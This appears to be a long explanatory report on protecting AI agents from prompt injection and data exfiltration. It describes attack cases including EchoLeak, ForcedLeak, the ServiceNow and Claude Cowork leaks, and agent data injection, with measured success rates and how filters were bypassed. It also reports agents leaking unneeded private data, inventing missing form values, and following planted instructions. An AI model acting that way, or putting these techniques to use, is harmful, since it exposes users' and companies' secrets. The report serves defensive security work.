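An agent that can read credentials can be tricked into leaking them. Anthropic has disclosed an internal exercise in which this happened. In February 2026, a researcher at the company emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run the prompt. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file containing credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and send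 them to an outside address. The employee ran it. The team then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of the runs.

This was a direct injection, since the instructions came from the user and not from a web page or a tool, so screening the content Claude fetched would have made no difference. Anthropic explains that the model's defences rely on the user's intent, and here the user had apparently asked for exactly what Claude did. The company adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The 96% success rate applies to one prompt in one exercise, so it does not measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

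Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model could have stopped the theft. Software could have blocked the outgoing request or stopped Claude from reading the folder with the AWS credentials. Restricting access to the folder doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. If a credential proxy had replaced the file, Claude would have had no key to send.

After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in the company's Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a unique marker to the thread so it could detect any agent that picked up the text.

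### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

All these methods require someone to decide which data a task needs. A fixed list of secrets is not enough, because whether a fact should be shared depends on the setting. For example, a restaurant may need to know about a guest's peanut allergy, but a recruiter arranging an interview usually does not.

The theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as an appropriate flow of information. It describes each flow by its sender, its receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, the setting, and the terms on which the information is shared, such as confidentiality. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, an AI agent may properly send a user's passport number to an airline for check-in, but sending it to a film recommendation website would violate the norms.

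*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into an agent. An assistant that holds a user's data may talk to a third party, for example to book a table. A dishonest third party may invent a reason, such as an emergency, for the assistant to reveal something private. To prevent this, the system selects the data before the third party communicates anything.

Let *t* be the user's task and *U* all the user's data. A first language model, the minimiser *M*, selects the data that the task needs:

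*U*(min) = *M*(*t*, *U*).

A second model then answers the third party's question *q* using only *q*, *t* and *U*(min). Even if the third party completely fools this model, it can obtain nothing outside *U*(min). The design is named after the physical gap that separates some secure computers from any network, because no message from the third party returns to the minimiser. If the third party has a good reason to ask for more, the system asks the user.

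The researchers created 20 fictional people with 26 items of data each and tested eight tasks, including a restaurant booking, a job interview and a doctor's appointment. They measured privacy as the share of inappropriate requests that failed to extract the data, and utility as the share of appropriate requests that the agent answered correctly. On an easier set of 20 items and six tasks, an ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra scored 94% for privacy when the third party simply asked for data, but 45% when the third party invented a reason. AirGapAgent scored 97% in both conditions.

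However, the AirGapAgent design answered fewer appropriate requests. Utility without an attack fell from 99% to 89% with Gemini Ultra, though the difference with GPT-4 was less than one percentage point. Under attack, GPT-4 scored 31% for privacy as an ordinary agent and 87% in the AirGapAgent design. The second score was below 100% because the minimiser sometimes passed on data it should have withheld, and no later step removed that data. The models tested date from early 2024, but the second model cannot reveal data it lacks, however capable it is.

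The minimiser did much worse when Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the general category of a task instead of the specific task. Average privacy fell from 97% to 69% on the full set, and from 96% to 50% for film recommendations. This weakness matters in practice because users often give assistants vague requests.

Gemini Ultra also helped decide which requests were appropriate. This probably favoured agents using the same model. Some of its judgements were debatable. For example, it classed holiday preferences as appropriate for a job interview, on the grounds that an employer might need them to schedule shifts.

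The design has a more basic problem with a mailbox, because strangers have written much of *U*. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume that the task and the user's data are trustworthy, which would mean that nothing the minimiser reads could attack it. If the minimiser reads the messages to decide which one contains the flight time, an attacker's email could influence the choice. A safer version might select messages by verified sender and date without giving their text to a model.

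### Agents with more data than they need

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) later tested how web agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude behave in realistic simulations when unnecessary data is available. It counted the use of sensitive information as acceptable only if the task required it. The agents tended to use unnecessary sensitive information by accident, and a defence written into the prompt reduced this leakage. The paper also suggests that such simulations measure an agent's behaviour more realistically than asking a model questions about privacy.

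*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a website asks an agent for something the user has not provided. The agent was authorised to use only the sources that the user gave it for the task, but it could also open more sensitive ones. The website then requested information found only in the more sensitive sources. For example, a shop's return form might ask for an order number that the user had left out but that the agent could find in the user's account.

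A person might leave the field blank or decide not to continue, but agents often searched *H* for the answer, and everything they read while searching was added to the context window. The form also had optional fields, with advice that extra details would make the process smoother, and agents filled in many of them with what they had found. The attacker needed only a form with ordinary visible text, not a prompt injection.

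The researchers tested three agent frameworks with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. They report an average unauthorised disclosure of about 37%. This figure measures how much the agents leaked in successful runs and is not the share of runs with a leak. It combines two averages, one for the user's own data and one for other people's. For the user's own data, each run received the score

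*OD* = (*B* + *V*) / 2,

where *B* is the share of sensitive categories disclosed and *V* is the same share with more weight on the most sensitive categories. The average was 36.2%. For other people, such as family members and travel companions, agents disclosed 38.6% of the details that the researchers had listed in advance.

Agents could complete the tasks without leaking data. When the user's summary contained every required item and the website did not encourage extra disclosure, they completed 83.3% of the tasks, and none of the failures came from unauthorised disclosure. But the website's owner writes the form and can always add a question the user did not expect.

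Cheong and colleagues also told the agents which sources they could open and which fields they could submit. On medical forms, these instructions eliminated unauthorised disclosure, but the success rate fell from 41.7% to about 30%, and agents still opened sensitive records they had been told to avoid. On travel bookings, the score for the user's own data fell from 34.9% to 8.8%, and the success rate fell from 50% to 31.7%. On product returns, the share of runs that succeeded without any leak rose from 21.7% to 56.7%.

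Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation and least privilege are necessary but insufficient. Their results are better evidence against limits that exist only as instructions. An agent that can open the order history has the privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, of opening it, regardless of its prompt. Software that blocked access to *H* would have prevented the agents from reading those records. The researchers also call for future defences that control access while the agent is working.

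Such a limit would not supply the missing information, though. In the job application test, three of the models made up a missing email address in every run instead of searching the sensitive sources for it, so all their applications failed. An agent with less data therefore needs a way to leave a field blank or ask the user.

The researchers' own defence checks the form just before submission. A separate model compares each field with the user's summary and deletes optional information that the summary does not support. In a test with three models, the defence reduced the score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2% and left the success rate unchanged at 65%. It could not remove private details that an agent had put in a required field, and it acted only after the agent had read the sensitive records. OpenAI similarly says that human approval can stop a message from going out but cannot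 undo a sensitive read.

### Unknown needs, old permissions and combined clues

Ji and colleagues formalize the difficulty of applying least privilege to an agent. They define *T*(*q*) as the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request *q*, and any action outside it exceeds the agent's proper privileges. Since this set is often unknown in advance, a real system can only approximate it. If the airline has changed the departure time, for example, the mail assistant might need to open a second message, and a strict limit would leave the user with the wrong answer.

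A developer can give an agent narrow access at first and let it ask for more. OpenAI advises companies to pause a task that outgrows its original scope and get a new decision, preferably for a limited time, instead of silently widening the agent's access. Attackers can exploit this approach, because a form with an unexpected question gives the agent an apparently legitimate reason to ask for more data. The user then has to judge whether the request makes sense.

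Data can also build up in an agent's memory. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, Atlas could save notes about a user's browsing, such as the site where they looked for dinner recipes or the shops where they bought tea. Users could keep a page out of these notes by hiding it from ChatGPT. If a mail assistant saves details from one task, a later session may load them even though its own permissions cover a different folder, so limits on the mailbox should also apply to the saved notes. Anthropic also warns that if an attacker's injected instruction is saved to memory, it returns each time the agent starts.

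Permissions accumulate because people forget to remove them. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that Arrakis Security analyzed thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but they kept their access. About a quarter of the inactive agents could still receive a start command from outside the company without verifying the sender, and 19% of the agents examined used keys and tokens that never expired.

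Arrakis sells security products, and its customers may not be typical of companies in general. Some agents also run only once a quarter, so 60 days of inactivity does not prove that nobody needs them. Even so, an expiry date would limit the damage from a forgotten permission without relying on anyone to remember it. A company that stops an agent also has to revoke the agent's token because, as OpenAI points out, a token that another service has already received may remain valid.

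Even carefully chosen data can reveal information that it doesn't state. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address containing someone's first and last name could help an attacker guess that person's ethnicity and gender, even if the minimiser has removed those two details. In the mailbox, one message might confirm a flight to another city, another a booking at a hotel beside a cancer clinic, and a third two weeks of leave from work. A filter that checks each message separately could pass all three, even though together they would suggest that the user is seriously ill.

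## Letting less untrusted content reach the model

A mail assistant that can open only the travel folder still reads whatever strangers get into that folder. Developers can therefore limit the untrusted text that reaches the model, as well as the private data. If an attacker's words never enter the context window, they can't make the agent leak data, and they also can't make it delete a file or report the wrong flight time. The difficulty is deciding, before the model reads a text, whether an attacker could have written it.

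### What counts as untrusted

Untrusted content is any text, image or file that an attacker could have written or altered. Examples include web pages and email from strangers. Shared documents that outsiders can edit are also untrusted, as are comments in code that anyone may contribute to. Programming agents also read untrusted documentation for packages, which are ready-made software that other people publish. Even an agent's own notes from earlier sessions, or a message from another agent, may repeat hostile content from a web page.

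Tool descriptions are an easily overlooked source of untrusted content because the agent reads them before it fetches anything. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep working across several requests, points out that a malicious description can lead an agent to choose or misuse a tool before the tool has returned any output. A company that screens every web page but lets staff connect any MCP server still exposes the model to untrusted text through the server's tool descriptions.

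Hostile text can also come from a company's own systems. ServiceNow makes software for handling support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can read and update those tickets. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created a test user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for an agent. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. The agent read the planted text and had a second agent copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the test user's ticket.

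Both agents had the administrator's permissions because, by default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the task, regardless of who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was active throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records out of the company. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) in November that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

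AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, recommends having people supervise powerful tools and splitting agents into separate teams, so that a harmless agent can't recruit a powerful one. Both measures limit the damage, but the hostile ticket still enters the context window. To keep it out, a company would have to treat a ticket as untrusted whenever its author has fewer rights than the person whose agent reads it.

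### Lists of permitted sites and senders

The simplest way to restrict sources is with a list. When an agent requests a web page, the software around the model compares the address with a list of permitted sites and fetches the page only if it finds a match. It has to check again if the site redirects the browser somewhere else. (Giving the agent stored copies of pages instead of live ones is a different measure, which mainly limits what the agent's requests can reveal.)

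The software checks an email's sender before adding the message to the context window. Anyone can type an airline's name into the sender field, so the software should rely on the mail provider's check that the message came from the airline's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

Suppose the mail assistant's software uses a list of 50 airlines to decide which flight messages the model can read. It lets through the real confirmation of tomorrow's flight and withholds an attacker's message about it. But if the user has booked for the first time with a small airline that isn't on the list, the software will withhold that confirmation too, and the assistant may report that there is no flight. This is worse than an error message because the user may believe it.

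A better design would tell the user when it withheld messages from unlisted senders. Ordinary software can display each sender's verified domain and let the user add it to the list, without showing the model any of the text. But the user then has to judge an unfamiliar domain, and an attacker can register one that looks like an airline's. This design also helps little with research on the open web, because someone who asks an agent to find sources they don't know about can't list them in advance.

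Many permitted sites also publish text by strangers. A shop's reviews come from anyone with an account, and a job site's listings come from thousands of employers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found 15,387 prompt injections on web pages and sorted them by who had put them there. Site operators were responsible for 78.4%. Another 20.1% were in material that sites host for others, such as job postings, and 1.4% were in user contributions such as comments. Permitting only sites with honest operators would have excluded most of these injections, but not the ones in listings and comments.

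Attackers can also take over a trusted account. If each sender on a list has, say, an independent 1% chance of losing control of its account in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5% for a list of five senders and 40% for a list of fifty. Even the longer list is much safer than letting anyone with the user's address write to the model, but removing senders the user no longer needs reduces the risk.

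### Filtering by author

On a site that mixes trusted and untrusted writers, software can filter individual contributions. GitHub returns each comment on an issue with a separate field naming the account that posted it. The software can check that field against a list of the project's maintainers and pass only their comments to the model. Such a filter would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack through the Pac-Man game, because the account that filed the planted issue did not belong to a maintainer. It would also have made the agent useless for going through bug reports from the public, which is a common reason to connect an agent to GitHub.

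An author field identifies the account that posted a text, but the text may have come from somewhere else. A maintainer may paste in a stranger's error report. An employee may forward a supplier's email or copy part of a web page into an internal document, and the software will record the employee as the author. Filtering by author works best where people mostly write their own material.

### Outside mail in an internal index

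Company assistants often answer questions through retrieval-augmented generation. Software builds an index of the company's documents. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the index for the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's context window. Microsoft 365 Copilot does this with the mail and files that the employee has permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this arrangement to steal a company's data with a single email, a flaw they called EchoLeak.

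*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker had no account at the company and could not ask Copilot anything. They could only send an employee an email that looked like normal business but contained instructions for an AI system. When the employee later asked Copilot about something internal, Copilot searched outside mail and internal files together, so it could retrieve the attacker's email as a relevant result. The model then had the email and the confidential material in the same context window.

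The model followed the planted instructions and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program then tried to load the image without the employee clicking on anything, and its request carried the details to the attacker.

Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter for links in Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which sites images could load from. The attack got past all three. None of them changed the underlying design, in which Copilot could pull any outsider's email into its context window just as it could an internal file.

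Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

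Reddy and Gujral describe Microsoft's changes partly at second hand, so this account of them is less certain. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. It also began removing some links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Reddy and Gujral recommend going further and never placing outside mail directly alongside internal documents. They also suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey it, though that again works only if the model follows the instruction.

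A company can enforce the separation in the index. The software uses the mail server's records to label each item as internal or external when it arrives, and leaves external items out of the search when someone asks about internal matters. No email from an outsider then appears beside the company's plans, no matter how many they send. However, Copilot may miss something relevant, such as a customer's objection to one of those plans. The restriction also doesn't help with the flight question, because the airline's confirmation is itself outside mail.

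### Removing hidden text and markup

Attackers often hide their instructions from human readers, for example with white text on a white background. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the injections in their collection were invisible to ordinary visitors. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers used an email with visually hidden instructions against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which had access to a Gmail inbox and the web.

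Software can remove much of this before the model reads the page. More than half of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' study were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of the page itself. An agent's software can discard these headers. It can also open the page in a browser, work out which text a person could see, and pass only that text to the model.

A simpler method is to delete the page's markup, the codes that control its layout, and keep all the words, but this can make injections more likely to succeed. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 pages with different injections and gave each one to 13 models in four formats to summarise, making 5,200 trials in all. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, compared with 1.1% when the markup was kept. Among small models, the rate for plain text was 8%.

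The researchers attribute the difference to the markup, which shows the model which passages are hidden. Without it, a concealed instruction looks like an ordinary paragraph. But part of the difference may arise because pages with markup are long. Models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of trials with markup, compared with 0.7% for plain text, and a model that fails this way neither obeys the attacker nor helps the user.

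Software can remove invisible text without having to understand it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the hidden injections in a large collection of real CVs contained no explicit instruction. A filter that searches for commands would probably miss these, but one that compares the text in the file with the text visible on the page could catch them whatever their wording.

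Filters may not catch every way of hiding text. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested a set of filters on artificial CVs that used nine methods of concealment, and 16.7% of the attacks still changed the screening outcome. Keeping the CV in a separate channel from the instructions reduced the measured success rate to zero. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one researcher's synthetic test, and an attacker might do better with a method the test did not include. Filters for hidden text also do not affect instructions that the attacker leaves visible.

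### Reducing content to fixed fields

For some tasks, the model doesn't need to read the stranger's text. For the flight question, a developer could define a form with fields for the flight number, date and departure time. A program, or a separate model without tools, fills in the form from the airline's email. Ordinary software then rejects any entry that doesn't fit the required pattern, and the assistant's main model sees only the completed form.

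This greatly limits what an attacker can send to the model. A departure time to the nearest minute has 24 × 60 = 1,440 possible values, or about 10.5 bits. An attacker who fully controls the field can choose among those values but can't write an instruction to search for password resets. The protection depends on tightly restricting every field. If the developer adds a free-text field for "remarks", the attacker can write whole sentences again.

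The attacker can still supply a false value. Only one of the 1,440 values is right, and the others could make the user miss the flight. In other tasks a false value can cost the user much more. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that follows exactly the steps its user intended but sends a payment to a bank account that an attacker chose. A fixed field doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's account number fits the required format. The developer therefore needs to combine this method with a check on the source, so that only the airline's verified messages can fill in the form.

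Other tasks don't fit into a form. An agent that reviews a paper or ranks products has to read what other people wrote in order to judge it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the resulting weakness judgement manipulation. The paper requires that the agent's decision, such as a score or a ranking, depend only on the parts of the untrusted material that are relevant to the task. For example, a sentence added to a product page shouldn't change the product's ranking if the sentence has no bearing on the product's quality. The standard is clear, but a filter that enforced it would have to determine which sentences are relevant, and that is much of the judgement the user wanted from the agent.

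### Provenance and false facts

All these methods rely on provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of content and how it reached the model. A mail provider stores the sender and the body of a message as separate fields, so a program can read one without confusing it with the other. In the context window, both fields become part of one text, and the model may misread where one ends and the other begins.

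Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed in July that attackers can exploit this. They divide the data an agent receives into trusted data *D*(T), such as the sender's address that the mail provider supplies, and untrusted data *D*(U), such as the body of the message. An attacker adds some text *A* to *D*(U). In an ordinary prompt injection, the model responds roughly as if *A* belonged to its instructions *I*:

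model(*I*, *D*(T), *D*(U) + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *D*(T), *D*(U)).

In an agent data injection, the model responds as if *A* belonged to the trusted data:

model(*I*, *D*(T), *D*(U) + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *D*(T) + *A*, *D*(U)).

The agent continues with the user's task but acts on false information. A coding agent told to apply a maintainer's fix might mistake a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and run the stranger's command. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They also got the same three agents to accept malicious code by making it appear that a review had already taken place. A planted product review could make three agents that operate a web browser (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) click the wrong button, for example one that buys something.

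The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in the second half of 2025. With structured records such as emails and calendar entries, attacks succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time. With web pages, the success rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew how the agent's software lays out its data, which is easy to discover for some products and harder for others.

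They then ran complete agents, using GPT-5.2, in simulated offices, banks and travel services. Of 935 ordinary injections, only 0.2% succeeded even without an added defence. That low figure comes from a fixed set of existing attacks, and attackers who revise their attempts may do better. The 108 data injections were far more successful:

| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
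|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Searches incoming text for hidden commands | 50.0% |
| Output check | Asks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | Settles the steps before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Adds unpredictable codes to the names of fields | 28.7% |
| Separate reader | Gives outside data to a model without tools | 25.0% |
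| Tool rules | Restricts what each tool may do | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking | Follows the origin of every value and blocks unsafe uses | 0% |

The input filter flagged none of the 108 data injections because it looks for text that reads like a command, and a false sender's name does not read like one. The output check referred only 14 of the attacks to a human because the agent's actions fit the user's request, and it gave the wrong reason for 13 of those 14.

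Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. In a less strict version of the same system, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the label from a value when a model extracted it from a longer text. Even software built to track provenance can therefore lose it when a model rewrites the data. With the random codes, the agent completed 83.3% of its legitimate tasks. The attacks that got past the codes mostly added an invented item to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent included in a total.

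These results also show that ordinary software should filter comments by author before the model reads them. A forged author name can deceive a model that has to decide which comments come from a maintainer. Software can read GitHub's own author field and delete strangers' comments, including any forgeries they contain, before passing the text to the model. Software should likewise check the list of airlines against the mail provider's record of the sender, not the model's impression of who wrote the message.

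OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that he knew of no fix that the companies had released or planned. The attacks were demonstrations, and nobody has publicly reported a real one.

### How common hostile content is

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases common in prompt injections, used Gemini to judge the intent behind each one, and checked the results by hand. They found many pranks, attempts to promote a business, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. A few injections were attempts to steal data, most of them crude. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, but a three-month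 rise from a low starting point is weak evidence of a trend.

Khodayari and colleagues give a better idea of the overall rate. In about half of the October 2025 archive, they found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or roughly one in 124,000. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections across all their sources were meant to obtain secret information. Far more were defensive, including 4,093 meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from automated collection.

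Security companies tend to describe the danger more dramatically. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's report for the security company Forcepoint, describes injections on ten live websites. One tries to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, another to make it delete files, and a third to make it reveal a secret key. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon. But the report shows only that people have published such instructions, not that they work. Some of the ten look like jokes, including an instruction to write a poem about corn, and the report identifies no victim and no agent that obeyed.

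Zhang and colleagues found injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 CVs that the recruitment company hireEZ had collected, more than a thousand times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the gap makes sense because a job applicant has something to gain and can expect software to read the CV. The same is true of an attacker who writes to an employee of a particular company, and neither survey of the web covered private mail.

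The web surveys probably also undercount hostile text. Both searched for known phrases, so they would miss most injections in unusual wording and any false fact that contains no command. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. A site can also show hostile text only to AI agents and send a harmless page to the archive, so no search of the archive would find the hostile text.

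## Closing the routes by which data can leave

A developer could instead let the mail assistant keep reading everything, including spam, and block its outbound channels. This is the main alternative to restricting what a model reads. Willison (2026) favours it because he considers the outbound channel by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making the system much less useful.

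He offers no measurements, but the flight question supports his view. Limits on senders or folders could hide the airline's confirmation, while the user loses nothing from a ban on sending. Closing exits can also save users work. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that blocks network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could do most of its work inside the sandbox without asking.

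The claim is weaker for agents that have to act in the outside world. An assistant that books flights must send the airline a name and a payment. An agent that researches the live web must also send out a request for every page of text it brings in, so a developer can't block the requests without losing the pages.

### Exits that look like reading

To open a web page, a program sends the page's address to the server that holds it, and the server's owner can record every address requested. An address can carry extra text after the name of the site. An attacker who controls a model can therefore collect private data by having the model request an address on the attacker's own site with the data at the end, even if no page exists at that address.

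Images work the same way, as in EchoLeak, and so do link previews, which some chat programs fetch as soon as an address appears. *Silent Egress*, a paper from February 2026, tested previews on an agent running entirely on local machines. Planted text caused an unintended outgoing request about 89% of the time, while the answer on the screen looked harmless. Safety checks that examined only the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. These rates come from one test setup, but they are a good reason to monitor network traffic as well as the model's output.

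Data can also leave through an email that an agent sends to its own user. In May 2026, Willison described a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that could email its user without approval. The email could contain images stored on an outside site. When the user opened it, the mail program requested the images from that site, and the requests could include download links for the user's files.

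### Tracing attacks from source to sink

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026) describes how the company uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering, to look for dangerous combinations of sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page or an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so engineers can stop it at the sink even if the attacker has already influenced the system.

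OpenAI expects some untrusted content to succeed in manipulating agents. Its example is an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attacker's email looked like a routine message from a colleague about a reorganisation, but it was meant to make the agent find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to an outside web address. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails.

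That figure is for one attack and one user request, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials. The request also helped the attacker, because the user told the agent to check every source that might be relevant. The example still shows why input filters miss such attacks. Nothing in the email was obviously out of place in an office, so a filter could recognise it as hostile only by knowing that its story was false. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

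The company models a defence on how an employer manages a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can pay out, whether or not the worker believes the customer.

ChatGPT's equivalent control, Safe Url, tries to detect when information the model learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI uses it for page visits in Atlas and for searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows about fail earlier because the model refuses, but it publishes no figures for this.

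OpenAI considered checking link addresses against a list of reputable sites, but *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes two problems with this approach. A reputable site may redirect the browser to another site, and a strict list produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

OpenAI chose to check the exact address instead. Its crawler, a program that collects public web pages, has no access to users' conversations. An address the crawler has already recorded is therefore unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and the agent may open it automatically. The crawler won't have recorded an address with a fresh login code at the end, so the software warns the user or sends the agent elsewhere.

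Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he says that OpenAI added a first version of the check that December but left it out of parts of its macOS and iOS apps. He considers the index a significant improvement, but still worries that a developer at OpenAI may build a new feature without knowing that the check exists.

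### Lockdown Mode

Safe Url has to assess each request. OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, which avoids many of these assessments by turning features off. Ordinary software enforces the mode's limits. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the setting on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans, and an update on 4 June extended it to personal accounts.

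Lockdown Mode disables Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. It also stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web or downloading files to analyse. Programs that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its workspace for text and code, can't use the network. Users can still upload their own files and generate images.

The model can still browse the web, but only through cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored. When the model requests a page, the software looks for a copy inside OpenAI's network, so the site's owner receives no request and learns nothing, even if the model has put a secret in the address. However, a copy may be old or missing. For the flight question, a cached page could give the scheduled departure time but not this morning's delay.

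Connected apps, such as a link to a mailbox, are harder to handle because they are both useful and risky. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that changes something, where these conflict with its protections. In workspaces that a company manages, administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, grades the choices for them:

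| App or action | OpenAI's grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of an untrusted app | High risk | The app itself may be hostile |
| Writing through a trusted app when it is unclear who can see the result | High risk | An attacker may be able to read what the agent writes |
| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium risk | The action still changes something outside the chat |
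| Reading through a trusted app | Medium risk | It writes nothing, but it gives the model data worth stealing |
| Searching an index that administrators manage | Medium risk | It avoids some live requests but can still expose sensitive data |

The grades for writing depend on who can see the result, because an agent can leak data by writing it where an attacker can read it. In one demonstration that Willison collected in 2025, a programming agent had full access to a company's database through an MCP server from Supabase, a database provider. An attacker opened a support ticket containing instructions, and the agent could copy secret keys from the database into that ticket. The attacker could then read the keys in the reply, even though the agent never contacted an outside website.

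An administrator could let the mail assistant read mail but not send it, and it could then answer the flight question in Lockdown Mode. The setting limits other uses much more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people whose position or work puts them at higher risk. So closing exits does little to limit an assistant that answers questions from data it already has, but it greatly limits one whose job is to work on the live web.

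Willison likes Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on another AI system that an attacker could also deceive. He also concludes from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against someone determined to steal data.

OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection even with the setting on. Data could still leave through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

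### Three exits that designers missed

Salesforce's Agentforce agents answer employees' questions about customer records. Salesforce let the agents' answers load images only from domains on a permitted list. In July 2025, the security company Noma found that one of these domains had expired and anyone could buy it. Noma bought the domain and showed that a planted sales enquiry could make an agent send customers' contact details there in a request for an image. It named the flaw ForcedLeak. According to Salesforce Ben, Noma considered the gap in the list essential to the data leaving.

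Salesforce took back the domain, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company also stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* dates this restriction to 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. Each domain must also stay under a trusted owner's control for as long as it is on the list.

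Claude Cowork's agent ran in a virtual machine that could contact very few sites, but it had to reach Anthropic's servers for the product to work, and those servers also accept file uploads from any Anthropic customer. In January 2026, two days after the product's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a planted instruction could make the agent upload a user's confidential files to an attacker's Anthropic account without anyone's approval. Rehberger had earlier found the same weakness in Claude's chat product, and PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged it at the time but did not fix it.

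The filter had worked as intended, because the destination was Anthropic. Anthropic now describes a list of permitted domains as a "capability grant", since it gives the agent every function that those domains offer. The company added a proxy to the virtual machine. The proxy lets through only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects those that use an attacker's key. This check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software.

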